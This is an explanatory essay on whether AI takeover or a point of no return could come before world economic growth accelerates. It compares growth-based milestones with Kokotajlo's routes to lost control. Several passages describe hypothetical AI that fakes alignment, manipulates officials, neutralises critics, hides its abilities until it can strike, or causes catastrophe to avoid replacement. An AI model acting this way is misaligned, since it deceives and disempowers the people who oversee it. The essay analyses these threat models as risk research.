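# Whether AI could take over or decisively transform the world before economic growth accelerates

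## The claim and the growth measures it disputes

Many people who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) use economic growth to mark its milestones. They call AI "transformative" once it could make the world economy grow about ten times faster than it does now, and they call the transition from weak to overwhelmingly powerful AI slow or fast depending on how output grows during it. Critics reply that the events people most need to foresee, such as a takeover by AI systems or a seizure of power by a small group that controls them, could happen while the economy is still growing at its usual pace.

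World output ordinarily grows by about 3 per cent a year. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, expects growth of 3.2 per cent in 2026 and 3.3 per cent in both 2027 and 2028, according to Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026). China Daily's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1%* (2026) reported that the International Monetary Fund's October forecast for 2026 was 3.1 per cent. Suppose that in such a year a company puts an AI system in charge of its research, and the system pursues aims its makers never intended. It has won over the executives and officials who could have shut it down, so nobody can now reverse the decision. Employers still pay wages, shops stay open, and statisticians later report, accurately, that the economy grew by 3 per cent, even though people have lost control of the future.

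Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, argued that AI taking over or transforming the world before growth accelerates is plausible enough to make growth a poor guide to when AI will become dangerous and how quickly it will get there. He objected both to definitions based on growth and to inferences drawn from it. Some people had reasoned that anyone who gave transformative AI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2032 should give nearly the same chance to 8 per cent world growth by 2025, because progress is usually continuous. Others held that such AI must be at least five years away, because otherwise it would already be adding to growth. If takeover or transformation can come before growth accelerates, ordinary growth does not show that either is far away.

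### Growth rates and doubling times

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of what a country produces in a year, and gross world product (GWP) is the total for the whole world. Economists compare years in real terms, with inflation removed. If the money value of output rises by 7 per cent while prices rise by 4 per cent, real output has grown by just under 3 per cent. All the growth criteria below are in real terms. GDP covers production for the market, which is only part of what people value, and *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) lists several things that AI makes harder to count, including free digital outputs and changes in quality.

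Growth compounds, so a doubling time conveys its size better than a percentage does. Output growing at a yearly rate *g* doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years, which is about 23 years at 3 per cent, a little over seven years at 10 per cent, and about two years and eight months at 30 per cent. Over a decade, an economy grows to about 1.3 times its starting size at 3 per cent, 2.6 times at 10 per cent, and nearly 14 times at 30 per cent.

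### Three growth criteria

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI as software that affects the world at least as profoundly as the industrial revolution did. Cotra put world growth at roughly 0.1 per cent a year before 1700 and roughly 1 per cent after 1850, and required AI to produce the same tenfold acceleration, assuming people used the software wherever it was profitable. In a 2021 interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Cotra described this as an economy that doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. Open Philanthropy gives the corresponding growth rate as roughly 20 to 30 per cent a year.

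The assumption about use matters because Cotra tried to forecast when somebody could afford the computation to train a single model that would bring about such growth if many copies of it were at work everywhere. That date could pass with no change in output. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) keeps the condition about use but drops the growth rate. It defines transformative AI as machines that can do every economically valuable task better than humans and so, "if implemented", automate human labour completely.

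In February 2018, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a different measure, which concerns takeoff, the passage from AI of modest influence to AI of overwhelming influence. According to AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), takeoff is slow on this measure if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. A four-year doubling takes average growth of 19 per cent a year, and a one-year doubling takes 100 per cent. "Slow" is relative here; the philosopher Nick Bostrom had used the word only for takeoffs lasting decades or centuries, and called a takeoff of months or years moderate.

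AI Impacts also applied a general form of this test to past growth in the world economy, checking whether every doubling in *n* years came after a completed doubling in 4*n* years or fewer. This was nearly always true, with only two apparent exceptions, both before 3000 BC. The older one seems to coincide with the beginning of agriculture, and the records for it are sparse.

A takeoff can fail Christiano's test even if AI advances steadily. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* explains why by splitting the economy into a part driven by AI and a part driven by everything else. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the AI part starts tiny and quadruples every year, while the rest grows at 3 per cent. Total growth stays close to 3 per cent while the AI part is small, then runs at about 4, 5, 12 and 36 per cent in successive years, and then output doubles within a year. Output rises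 by only two-thirds over the four years before that doubling, so the takeoff counts as fast even though the AI part grew at a constant rate. If the AI part had tripled every year instead, the takeoff would narrowly have counted as slow.

"Explosive growth" is the simplest of the three criteria. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, used the term for growth in GWP of more than 30 per cent a year, a rate that Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* calls unprecedented even for developing countries that are catching up fast. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, tightened the definition by requiring a year's real GWP, as measured by statistical agencies, to exceed 130 per cent of its highest level in any earlier year. This excludes recoveries from a crash. If a disaster cut world output from 100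 to 60, and output rose to 84 the next year, growth that year would be 40 per cent, but output would still be below its earlier peak. The 30 per cent figure remains in use. The forecasts compared in AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) have AI adding between 0.1 and 30 per cent to annual growth.

Cotra's definition depends on how much AI could change output if people deployed it, while Christiano's test and the explosive-growth mark depend on how much output actually changes. If a government trained software that met Cotra's definition but never deployed it, transformative AI would exist and the world economy would still be growing at 3 per cent. Kokotajlo thinks Cotra's definition is much better than dating AI by the first year in which world output doubles, but he rejects it too, because the abilities needed to take power may differ from those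 needed to speed up a whole economy.

Kokotajlo's own mark for a noticeable acceleration is lower than any of these: world growth of about 9 per cent a year or more.

| Yearly growth | Doubling time | Where the figure comes in |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 years | The world economy in 2026, roughly |
| 9% | 8 years | Kokotajlo's noticeable acceleration |
| 19% | 4 years | The earlier doubling in Christiano's test |
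| 20–30% | 3.8 to 2.6 years | Cotra's transformative AI, if used wherever profitable |
| 30% | 2.6 years | Explosive growth |
| 100% | 1 year | The later doubling in Christiano's test |

Whether a takeover comes before growth accelerates can depend on which of these thresholds we use. If a takeover happened in a year of 12 per cent growth, it would come after the acceleration by Kokotajlo's standard but before it by the standard of explosive growth. People using different standards could then each claim to have predicted the outcome, even if they agreed on all the facts.

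### The events that might come first

In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Kokotajlo describes a takeover in the obvious sense as an AI or group of AIs having firm political control of the world, giving orders to people and holding a monopoly on violence. Kokotajlo then argues that this is the wrong event to put a date on. A small group of people could also seize power in this sense, with AI systems doing much of the work. Such a takeover would be hard to miss once complete, but the steps that made it possible might have gone unnoticed.

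One of those steps could be gaining a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for a lead in technology or other resources large enough to let its holder take control of the world. The holder might be an AI system, a company or a state. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that what counts as one depends on the period, since a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. A patient holder could keep its advantage secret for years without using it. Some catastrophes would not require such an advantage, since an AI system could destroy civilisation and itself without ever having been able to control the world.

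The point of no return is the time after which people have lost most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Kokotajlo prefers this date to the date of takeover because it tells people how long they have left to act. He gives three examples in which it passes before any AI governs anything. In the first, a superhuman AI system is still confined, but nobody knows how to make it safe, rival developers will soon build and release their own, and there is no time to talk them out of it. In the second, individually weak AI systems have spread through the economy and make so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow down. In the third, AI has become good at persuasion and little else, and public debate has decayed so much that neither governments nor AI projects will take the danger seriously. Economic growth need not have risen in the first and third examples, but it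 may well have in the second, where Kokotajlo has AI "beginning to drive a slow takeoff". A point of no return can therefore come years before any visible catastrophe but after growth has started to rise.

Kokotajlo allows that influence over the future might decline over several years rather than disappear in one day. In that case the "date" is a convenience, and anyone who claims it came before growth accelerated has to choose a cutoff for each of two gradual processes.

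Disempowerment is the sudden or gradual loss of people's ability to steer what happens to them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe disempowered people as unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. They argue that this could happen without a coup or a sudden jump in AI capabilities, as companies, states and cultures come to depend less and less on human participation. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which criticises such scenarios, contrasts this kind of institutional drift with the sudden takeovers in older accounts. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic means of regaining it.

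A gradual loss of this kind may not become visible on any particular day. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich in absolute terms while their share of economic influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs inside a wealthy economy. They expect relative disempowerment to come with substantial growth, which would hide the shift in power. This objection to growth figures differs from Kokotajlo's because the figures would rise, perhaps a good deal, and people would take the rise as good news.

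### Three meanings of "before"

If the event is the point of no return, the claim that it comes before growth accelerates can still mean three things, which have different implications for the growth criteria.

The claim can also mean that the point of no return comes before anyone has AI able to raise growth much (the capability reading). A system might be very good at politics or war but poor at most paid work. The point of no return would then come before even Cotra's transformative AI, so a perfect forecast of transformative AI would be too late as a date for the point of no return.

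The deployment reading is milder: AI that could speed up the economy exists, but firms have not yet used it widely enough, or for long enough, for output to respond. Cotra's criterion holds up reasonably well here, because the software that meets it arrives before control is lost. Christiano's test and the explosive-growth mark do not, because both depend on output, which has not yet responded. Kokotajlo argues for both the capability reading and the deployment reading.

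On the statistics reading, output has already begun to climb, but the published figures do not show it. Agencies need time to collect and revise their data, and the accounts may omit some gains. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* lists productivity growth outside the standard accounts among the signs to track, but notes that regularly maintained estimates of it are hard to find. This is the least alarming of the three readings, because better statistics would partly fix the problem. It still affects the criteria, because nobody can confirm a four-year doubling until the output data for all four years are in, and a boom that the agencies failed to record would not count as explosive growth under Erdil and Besiroglu's definition.

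In the 2020 essay, Kokotajlo called it "reasonably likely" that the point of no return would come before growth accelerated, but granted that it might instead come at the same time or years later. In a later comment on the essay, Kokotajlo made the stronger claim that the point of no return will probably come first, and that most of the risk from AI lies in scenarios where it does. By Kokotajlo's account of a conversation between them, Christiano still expected growth to accelerate first, partly because companies could turn new AI into products much faster than they have with past technologies.

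The claim that a loss of control could come before growth accelerates needs different evidence from the claim that it probably will. One credible path to a loss of control at 3 per cent growth is enough to establish the weaker claim. The stronger one requires comparing how likely and how quick the paths to each outcome are, so a list of ways in which power might shift before growth accelerates cannot settle it. A reader can therefore agree with Christiano on the likely order and with Kokotajlo on the use of growth as a safety signal. For example, someone who puts the chance of a point of no return before growth accelerates at one in five rejects the stronger claim, but would still be unwise to treat a year of ordinary growth as proof of safety.

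## The argument from separate capabilities and separate delays

In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (December 2020), Kokotajlo considers what could make the world economy grow noticeably faster. He thinks it very unlikely that space mining, fusion power or 3D printing will do so within about twenty years. Robots might, but only once AI has become much better at seeing, moving and following instructions. Faster growth would then result from new AI capabilities and come some time after them. He compares predicting AI from growth trends to predicting fossil fuel use from the trend in global temperature.

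A point of no return caused by AI would also be an effect of AI capabilities, though perhaps of different ones, since persuading a cabinet takes different skills from running a warehouse. Each set of capabilities needs time to have its effect. For AI to raise world growth, firms have to build products around it and sell them widely, whereas a point of no return might require only that a few officials make a bad decision. Kokotajlo therefore sees no reason to expect the two events to happen at the same time.

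*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* similarly distinguishes how quickly AI capabilities improve from how quickly their impact on some part of the world grows. Deployment decisions and various bottlenecks affect impact much more than they affect capabilities. One of the paper's milestones, "20%-AI", is AI that could readily automate a fifth of economic tasks, whether or not anyone has deployed it.

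### The argument as an inequality

Let the "takeover capability" be whatever AI abilities would bring about a point of no return, even though some of the routes below involve no literal takeover. The "takeover lag" is the time between that capability existing and the point of no return. The growth capability and the growth lag are the corresponding terms for a noticeable acceleration in world output. The point of no return comes first when:

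> takeover capability date + takeover lag < growth capability date + growth lag

AI can therefore gain the ability to take over after it gains the ability to accelerate growth and still take over before growth accelerates, as long as the time between gaining the two abilities is shorter than the difference between the two lags.

Here is an example with invented dates. AI that could raise world growth to 9 per cent exists in 2030, but firms take six years to build the factories and reorganise the work, so growth accelerates in 2036. AI that could bring about a point of no return doesn't appear until 2033, but it needs only one year to do so, and the point of no return comes in 2034, two years before growth accelerates. People tracking economic output would have had no warning, but they would have had four years' notice if they had tracked what AI could do for the economy.

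The takeover lag is shorter if it is measured to the point of no return rather than to the takeover itself. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Kokotajlo supports this choice by quoting the philosopher Toby Ord, who advises people thinking about catastrophes to focus on "the time of action" rather than on when the catastrophe happens. An AI system might need years to conquer the world after the last chance to stop it, and those years do not count towards the lag. Measuring to complete political control would include them, making it more likely that growth accelerates first.

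The lag can even be negative. If nobody can stop developers from building an uncontrollable system, the point of no return passes before the system exists. The date of the point of no return also depends on which remedies we count. Ordinary campaigning might be hopeless while an emergency agreement between governments would still work. Someone who counts only campaigning will put the point of no return earlier, and may give a different answer about whether growth came first.

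### The routes and the terms they change

Kokotajlo lists nine ways a point of no return could come before growth accelerates. The last is "unknown unknowns", and each of the other eight changes at least one term of the inequality.

| Route | What it changes |
|---|---|
| All the important skills arrive together, quickly | Capability dates nearly coincide, and the takeover lag is shorter |
| AI carries out a political or military takeover | Earlier takeover capability, or a takeover lag shorter than the growth lag |
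| AI neutralises its opponents | Earlier takeover capability and shorter takeover lag |
| People use AI tools recklessly | Earlier takeover capability |
| States or companies hoard the technology | Longer growth lag |
| AI persuasion damages public reasoning | Earlier takeover capability |
| Catastrophes become easier to cause | Earlier takeover capability, perhaps a shorter takeover lag |
| Research tools improve one another | Takeover capability arrives during the growth lag |

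A political or military takeover could come first if the skills it needs are easier to develop than those for speeding up a whole economy. Researchers have misjudged before which skills would be hard for AI. A takeover could also come first if it takes less time. Faster growth may require firms to design and test new products and robots, build factories and chip plants, and compete with established companies that have already paid their fixed costs. Regulation could add to the delay. Kokotajlo notes that Cortés conquered Mexico in only two years, though he grants that wars often take longer, and he suspects that politics is faster than war.

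An AI system whose aims differ from its makers' could win without ruling anyone if it neutralised the people who would stop it, because it would then have time to pursue its aims. If its developers' safety method has failed, the system has to persuade executives and officials that the method worked and that the critics are paranoid, which many respected people will be telling them anyway. Rival AI systems might not help the critics, because they could share an interest in sidelining human safety advocates. In 2020 Kokotajlo described these critics as a tiny group of researchers and "weirdos" who write blog posts. It would be harder to get officials to ignore a legislature or a mass movement.

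The AI need not have aims of its own. A company or government project that dismisses the risks could use its latest systems to win the argument against its critics. AI persuasion could also degrade public debate, doing similar damage without anyone intending it. Either could happen while AI is still poor at most paid work, which supports the claim that the takeover capability could arrive before the growth capability.

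Kokotajlo also suggests that an existential catastrophe, one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects, may be easier to cause than faster growth. He says that dozens of actors could already cause such a catastrophe, while none could accelerate the world economy. If that is right, it also shows that the takeover lag can be long, since all of those actors have so far held back. The lag is short only if someone wants the catastrophe or causes it by accident. He imagines an AI system causing one as part of a blackmail attempt, or because it expects to be replaced by other systems with different aims. People might also cause one, by accident or on purpose, if the tools spread widely enough.

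In a cold war between great powers, governments might hoard AI by keeping most of the best research off the market. The economy would then grow more slowly than it could. Hoarding delays growth but does not bring about a point of no return, so it matters only in combination with another route. A state that keeps AI out of its own economy also gives up income that a rival could earn by using it, so a long period of hoarding probably requires a large technological lead.

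Research tools could produce the pattern in the invented example. Firms spend the early 2030s building products around the AI of 2030, while researchers use the same AI to develop better research tools, which they then use to develop even better ones. By the time the AI of 2030 has raised growth, its successors have existed for years, and one of them may be able to bring about a point of no return very quickly.

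Kokotajlo argues that having several routes to a point of no return makes it more likely that at least one will come before growth accelerates. In the version of *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, he considers the objection that AI has many more ways to be economically useful than to cause a point of no return, so some acceleration should come first. He replies that faster growth requires automating an unusually large share of human tasks, say 30 per cent, and that by then AI may well be able to do enough tasks to enable at least one point of no return.

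How well this answer works depends on how many skills a route requires. If the automated 30 per cent were a random selection of tasks, it would have a 30 per cent chance of including any particular skill, but less than a 3 per cent chance of including all three skills that a route requires, and about a quarter of 1 per cent if the route requires five. A route that needs only persuasion would therefore be much more likely to be available than one that needs everything an army does. Real automation is not random, since related skills tend to be automated together, and if desk work is easier to automate than physical work, political skills could be among the early ones. Either pattern would raise the odds, but the answer still relies on some route needing only a few skills.

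### One expensive system or many cheap workers

New AI abilities tend to appear first in systems that are very expensive to run, and then become cheaper as computing costs fall and methods improve. Kokotajlo thinks this could let AI gain influence before it raises economic growth. Speeding up the whole world economy may mean automating many jobs, and firms will not do that until AI costs less than the workers. But one very capable system might be enough to be the power behind a political faction, even if it cost a million dollars a day, which a large company or a government could afford.

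We can convert the difference in cost into a delay. One of Kokotajlo's scenarios has an AI system that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. If it does the same work as an employee who costs $50 an hour (a figure chosen for illustration), its cost has to fall 200-fold before an employer could save money by replacing the employee. That takes more than seven and a half years if the cost halves every year, but only about two years and four months if it falls tenfold every year. The difference in cost therefore matters less if prices fall quickly after an ability first appears.

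An expensive system could also raise growth without replacing cheap labour. A system that cost $10,000 an hour could earn that back many times over by designing a much better battery. Growth would still lag while manufacturers built and sold the battery, but the cost of the AI would no longer hold it back. The cost argument is therefore persuasive if growth has to come from automating ordinary jobs, but much weaker if it can come from research.

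### What uncertainty can support

Kokotajlo places the burden of proof on anyone who claims that faster growth and the point of no return will probably happen at the same time. They would have to show that the two sets of capabilities are closely related and that the lags are similar, so he concludes that "variance and uncertainty are on my side". He is right that the two dates are unlikely to match by coincidence, because there are many more ways for them to differ.

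However, people who use economic growth as a warning need it to accelerate long enough before an AI takeover or decisive transformation for someone to act. The two events do not need to coincide. Uncertainty about their timing does not by itself make either order more likely.

Suppose someone's best guess is that growth will accelerate three years before the point of no return, with errors that follow a bell curve. If the standard deviation is three years, the point of no return has a 16 per cent chance of coming first. The chance rises to 31 per cent if the standard deviation is six years and to 40 per cent if it is twelve. More uncertainty brings the chance closer to 50 per cent but never above it. So to argue that the point of no return probably comes first, Kokotajlo needs specific reasons to think that the takeover side of the inequality is smaller, such as the point about cost or the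 ease of neutralising a few opponents.

Only uncertainty about the gap between the two events affects how confident someone can be about their order. Someone unsure whether powerful AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050 can still be confident about which event comes first, because slower AI progress would delay both.

Kokotajlo also sketches a "fork argument" based on whether the strategically important AI skills arrive together. If they do, he expects AI to go from doing nothing important, to doing everything badly and expensively, to doing everything well and cheaply, with growth accelerating shortly after the point of no return. If they do not, the skills that raise growth could come before or after those that cause a point of no return. He concludes that growth is a poor guide in both cases.

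But skills could arrive together without arriving quickly. If AI spent ten years doing everything badly and expensively, firms would have time to use it wherever that was good enough. Growth might then rise well before anyone lost control, which would make it quite a good guide. So the fork works only if AI also improves quickly compared with the growth lag. And if the skills arrive separately, either growth or takeover could come first, by Kokotajlo's own account. The fork therefore supports the claim that growth is a noisy proxy more strongly than it supports the claim that takeover probably comes first.

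Kokotajlo warned in 2020 that his arguments "aren't conclusive", and added that a point of no return after growth accelerated would also show that growth is only loosely connected to what matters. His later self-review makes the stronger claim about order but does not compare how likely each order is, so the claim still depends on how likely one finds the routes in the original list.

### Five conditions in place of growth

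Kokotajlo would also stop using growth to measure how fast a takeoff is. He proposes judging it by five conditions in the "crucial period", the time leading up to the first major potential point of no return:

- **Warning shots:** smaller AI failures happen before catastrophic ones, and people can learn from them.
- **Heterogeneity:** the AI systems that matter differ from one another, unlike a set of adapted copies of one model.
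- **Risk awareness:** far more people are far more worried about AI.
- **Multipolarity:** many projects contribute to progress in AI, so no small group of them dominates.
- **Craziness:** important things are happening fast, and new technology has changed the strategic situation in ways people did not expect.

The more fully these conditions hold, the slower the takeoff. Ofer, a reader commenting on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, proposed adding foreseeability, the condition that nobody creates AI with a transformative ability while most influential actors think such AI is very unlikely to exist within a year. Kokotajlo liked the idea and suggested a general category for how surprised the relevant people are. When a reader on the EA Forum suggested adding cooperation, Kokotajlo agreed that his list was not exhaustive.

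These conditions describe how well placed people are to respond, which is not quite the same as how slowly AI progresses. Two hectic years with many rival projects and frequent accidents could meet all five, even though twenty years of steady progress inside one secretive project would fail several. Whether to call that a "slow takeoff" is partly a question of words, but the practical question is whether growth could serve as a proxy for the conditions. Kokotajlo thinks the conditions probably correlate with Christiano's four-year doubling test, but not very strongly, and describes two scenarios in which the two give different results.

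In one scenario, takeoff is slow by the five conditions but fast by Christiano's test. Useful AI takes several years to spread through the economy, weaker systems are already very profitable, accidents have alarmed people, and many projects are competing. Then a developer creates artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the range of human abilities. The AGI only pretends to share its makers' aims, and it neutralises its opponents before economic growth has risen. Soon afterwards, research speeds up so much that world growth jumps from 3 per cent a year to 300 per cent, doubling output every six months.

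In the other, a government and a leading technology company together take over the country's major computing centres and build the AGI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. It is worse than people at recognising and handling objects, but better at science and at predicting human behaviour, and clever enough to neutralise its opponents. Its cost, a shortage of computing power and the restrictions its makers have placed on it limit its effect on the economy, so world output doubles over four years before it doubles in one. This takeoff is slow by Christiano's test, but Kokotajlo counts it as fast.

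In both scenarios, people pass the point of no return before growth accelerates. So even if a government knew that the world would pass Christiano's test, it would not know whether people would lose control before growth rose.

Growth has the advantage of being measurable. Nobody can score the five conditions precisely, or be sure which period is the crucial one while living through it. Kokotajlo accepts this, because he prefers a vague definition of the right thing to an exact definition of the wrong one. He also considers the market value of leading AI companies a significantly better proxy than world output, though still not a great one. Share prices can rise on expected profits before the growth lag ends, but they give no warning about a system that investors have not heard of.

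Forecasts of capability milestones don't depend on how long economic growth takes to follow. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo, forecasts when AI will fully automate coding and when it will be much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. A forecaster who uses these dates still has to estimate how much later a point of no return would come.

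### Shorter product cycles

Christiano's reply that companies could develop AI products unusually quickly is about the growth lag. According to Kokotajlo, Christiano expected companies to deploy each generation of AI and speed up the economy with it in the months or years before a substantially better generation appeared.

If this is right, growth could accelerate before a takeover even if neither capability date changes. In the invented example, cutting the growth lag from six years to two moves the acceleration from 2036 to 2032, a year before the takeover capability exists. Any growth lag under four years would put the acceleration first.

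But product development is only part of the growth lag. In a debate published by Bankless, one participant argues that users must then learn to fit new capabilities into their work, and that the slowest step is adapting business models, laws and norms. A company might write a diagnostic program in a week but wait years for hospitals to reorganise around it. Reorganisation can even reduce output at first, as Matthew Barnett argued in a comment on Kokotajlo's essay, quoting the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt on the costly restructuring that steam engines, electric dynamos and computers required. Automation may also need a great deal of investment first. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab notes that some forms of capital could multiply before automation is extensive enough to raise output greatly.

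Quick deployment could also shorten the takeover lag. If ministries and large firms adopt a new AI system within months, a system with hidden aims gains access just as quickly to the people whose trust it needs. And if AI speeds up product development, it may also speed up the development of better AI. Even if firms cut their growth lag from six years to six months, a takeover could still come before growth accelerates if a dangerous successor arrived after three months and acted at once.

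Christiano's reply is therefore strongest if AI improves steadily enough for companies to make full use of each generation, and weakest if research tools rapidly improve one another. Governments could affect which happens. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a 2026 scenario by Kokotajlo's team in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, and the economy grows extremely fast in the meantime.

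## The argument that weaker AI would raise growth first

Christiano's point about product cycles is part of a broader argument in his February 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. He argues that before anyone can build an AI system able to take over the world, somebody will be able to build a slightly worse one, which he expects to transform the economy. Growth would then accelerate while people still had control.

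Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects advanced AI to kill everyone with little economic warning, answered the essay passage by passage in September 2021 and then debated it with Christiano. Their main disagreement in the debate transcript (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021) is about the years before superintelligent AI exists.

### Four premises

Christiano's argument has four premises:

1. **Continuity:** before people can build a very powerful AI system, they can build a slightly worse one.
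2. **Impact:** the slightly worse system would raise growth almost as much and give its owners almost as much military power.
3. **Investment:** developers see powerful AI coming, spend heavily on it and design it to be useful, so they leave few easy improvements unmade.
4. **Deployment:** today's AI is slow to deploy and very powerful AI would be fast, so the AI in between would take an intermediate time.

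Suppose a developer could raise $10 billion to train a system able to take over the world. Christiano argues that six months earlier, somebody would almost certainly have found it worthwhile to raise half as much for a weaker system that could still transform the world, because it would have earned enormous profits in the meantime. A rival could also have spent less money earlier to gain a large military advantage, then used it to seize the developer's property before the more powerful system was ready. Output and military power would therefore both rise before anyone had a decisive strategic advantage.

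Christiano applies the same reasoning to self-improvement and expects AI that is mediocre at improving AI to come before AI that is great at it. At some point, people and AI together make progress twice as fast as people would alone. He suggests that their speed might double again after another six months, and then again after three more.

If each doubling took half as long as the one before, the whole sequence would take a year, since 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … months add up to 12. At most one of the four years in Christiano's growth test could fall inside that period. Even if output grew by 50 per cent in that year, it would have to grow by about 10 per cent in each of the previous three to double over the four years. So AI would have to raise growth substantially before it had doubled the speed of AI research. Continuity does not guarantee this, because a smooth process can also be short. Christiano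 also needs the impact and deployment premises to show that growth would be faster for several years.

### Growth as a barometer

In the essay, Christiano calls world output a good barometer for AI's other transformative effects, including large military advantages. This only requires growth to respond to the same improvements in AI that produce those effects, even if growth doesn't cause them. He expects the important abilities to be general, so that AI good enough to redesign a factory could also redesign a weapon. In the debate with Yudkowsky, he thought it unlikely that a technology could help with general problem solving but be useless for what people already do with machine learning.

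If he is right, rising growth would warn people about dangers not directly related to the economy. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains why this would matter. In a slow takeoff, researchers could test AI systems slightly less capable than humans and persuade governments to prepare. In a fast one, they would need their safety methods ready before the dangerous system existed, with nothing similar to test them on beforehand.

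The barometer would miss the persuasion routes in Kokotajlo's list, because they do not depend on general abilities. Even an accurate barometer might not change what people do. Larsen, in *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, calls the four-year test arbitrary and warns that people easily slip in further assumptions, such as that a slow takeoff means everyone recognizes the danger. In Yudkowsky's example, Covid-19, everybody knew about the pandemic, but the American drug regulator kept to its slow pace, and rich countries lost interest in building more vaccine factories once they had most of their own doses.

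### Precursors that do very little

Yudkowsky disputes the impact premise. He accepts that almost every invention has a precursor. The first nuclear pile, for example, was almost critical an hour before it became critical. But he denies that a precursor with 95 per cent of the technology must have even 10 per cent of the effect.

Yudkowsky compares AI that improves itself to a nuclear pile, in which a small technical difference can have a very large effect. When an atom splits, it releases neutrons that may split other atoms. The multiplication factor is the average number of further splits that each split directly causes. At a factor of 0.999, one split leads to about 1,000 in total before the chain dies out, while at 1.001 the chain can keep growing until something stops it. He thinks AI could cross a similar threshold when each improvement it makes to itself leads to more than one further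 improvement of the same size.

His main example is the difference between chimpanzees and humans. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of the same "brain tech" as humans, but nowhere near 10 per cent of humanity's effect on the environment. AI could also cross that gap quickly. Astral Codex Ten compares the 500 million years since the Cambrian period with the history of AI since 1955. On that scale, the seven million years between chimpanzees and humans correspond to about one year of AI research. A chimpanzee-level AI probably couldn't double world output, so the world would have human-level AI a year later without an economic boom first. Astral Codex Ten calls the comparison forced.

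Christiano replies that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, not usefulness. Survival and reproduction depended very little on science or technology, so a few simple changes could greatly improve abilities in those areas. AI developers want those abilities and will pay for them. Astral Codex Ten compares evolution to a company that makes brilliant products but has forgotten to open a sales department. When it opens one, sales jump from almost nothing to millions, but only because the boss had missed an obvious way to make money for years. If developers have been trying to make AI useful all along, they should have fewer sudden gains left to find, so the investment premise supports the impact premise.

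Yudkowsky answers that evolution selected humans for chipping handaxes and outwitting one another, not for building nuclear plants, yet the resulting brains were general enough for nuclear physics. He concludes that for some designs, a small change makes a mind much more general, whatever the designer was aiming at.

This shows that such a jump is possible, but it is weak evidence that AI has one still to come. *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress* discusses a possible earlier innovation in the brains of primates and birds. According to measurements cited by Carl Shulman, a researcher who largely sides with Christiano, a rodent brain needs about 40 times the mass to hold ten times as many neurons, while a primate brain needs only about 13 times. The decisive change may then have been a brain design that scaled well, which later evolution enlarged. Ajeya Cotra asked why the corresponding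 change in AI should still lie in the future. It might have been the invention of neural networks, or of backpropagation, the standard method for training them. If so, AI developers are already at the scaling stage, which Christiano expects to be fairly smooth.

Yudkowsky has another reason, unrelated to biology, to expect precursors to have little visible effect. An AI system that can hide only 95 per cent of the meaning of its actions will behave itself because it expects to get caught, but a slightly better one that can hide everything has no such reason to wait. Astral Codex Ten imagines a hostile AI whose IQ is 200, doubles every six months and must reach 800 before it can build a weapon that would destroy humanity. Its best strategy is to wait a year while pretending to be less intelligent than it is, which would also keep economic growth lower than it could have been.

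If an AI system conceals abilities from its developers, they can't sell those abilities, however much they invest. But a system must already be able to plan and deceive to do this, and some of its predecessors presumably could not. Those earlier systems could still raise growth if they were useful enough and were in use for long enough. Deception therefore removes the last part of the warning that faster growth would give. How much that matters depends on how long AI is economically powerful before it becomes good at hiding its abilities.

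### Rules and institutions that keep AI out

Yudkowsky also argues that useful AI might hardly affect output because regulators and institutions would keep it out of the industries where it could do the most good. This is an objection to the deployment premise, and it could be correct even if AI improved smoothly.

Yudkowsky says researchers could already design a vaccine in a day, so a system that designs one in an hour gains almost nothing while approval still takes far longer. He thinks most of the cost of aircraft comes from regulation, and that the law prevents people from building many of the houses they want. Governments can forbid AI to build those houses too. Perfect translation software would not bring down the barriers to trade and migration, because language is only one of them. Even a driverless car that handles 99 per cent of road situations is almost worthless in an ordinary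 city. In Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, a follow-up discussion held later the same month, Yudkowsky notes that somebody could build new cities with fenced roads where only such cars were allowed, but nobody is doing so.

He concludes that the modern economy rewards cleverness only when there is enough of it to get around the rules. Earlier electronic currencies were already illegal, so one that was 10 per cent better would have failed, but Bitcoin escaped the regulators for long enough to become enormous. An AI system able to get around governments on that scale might be too dangerous for its effect on growth to matter.

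Christiano answered that AI could help people make factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment, power lines, computers and everything else that goes into a data centre. Some governments might refuse to build them, but he thought it unlikely that the whole world would. Yudkowsky replied that the whole developed world refuses open borders, and that regulators in different countries copy one another's mistakes very closely.

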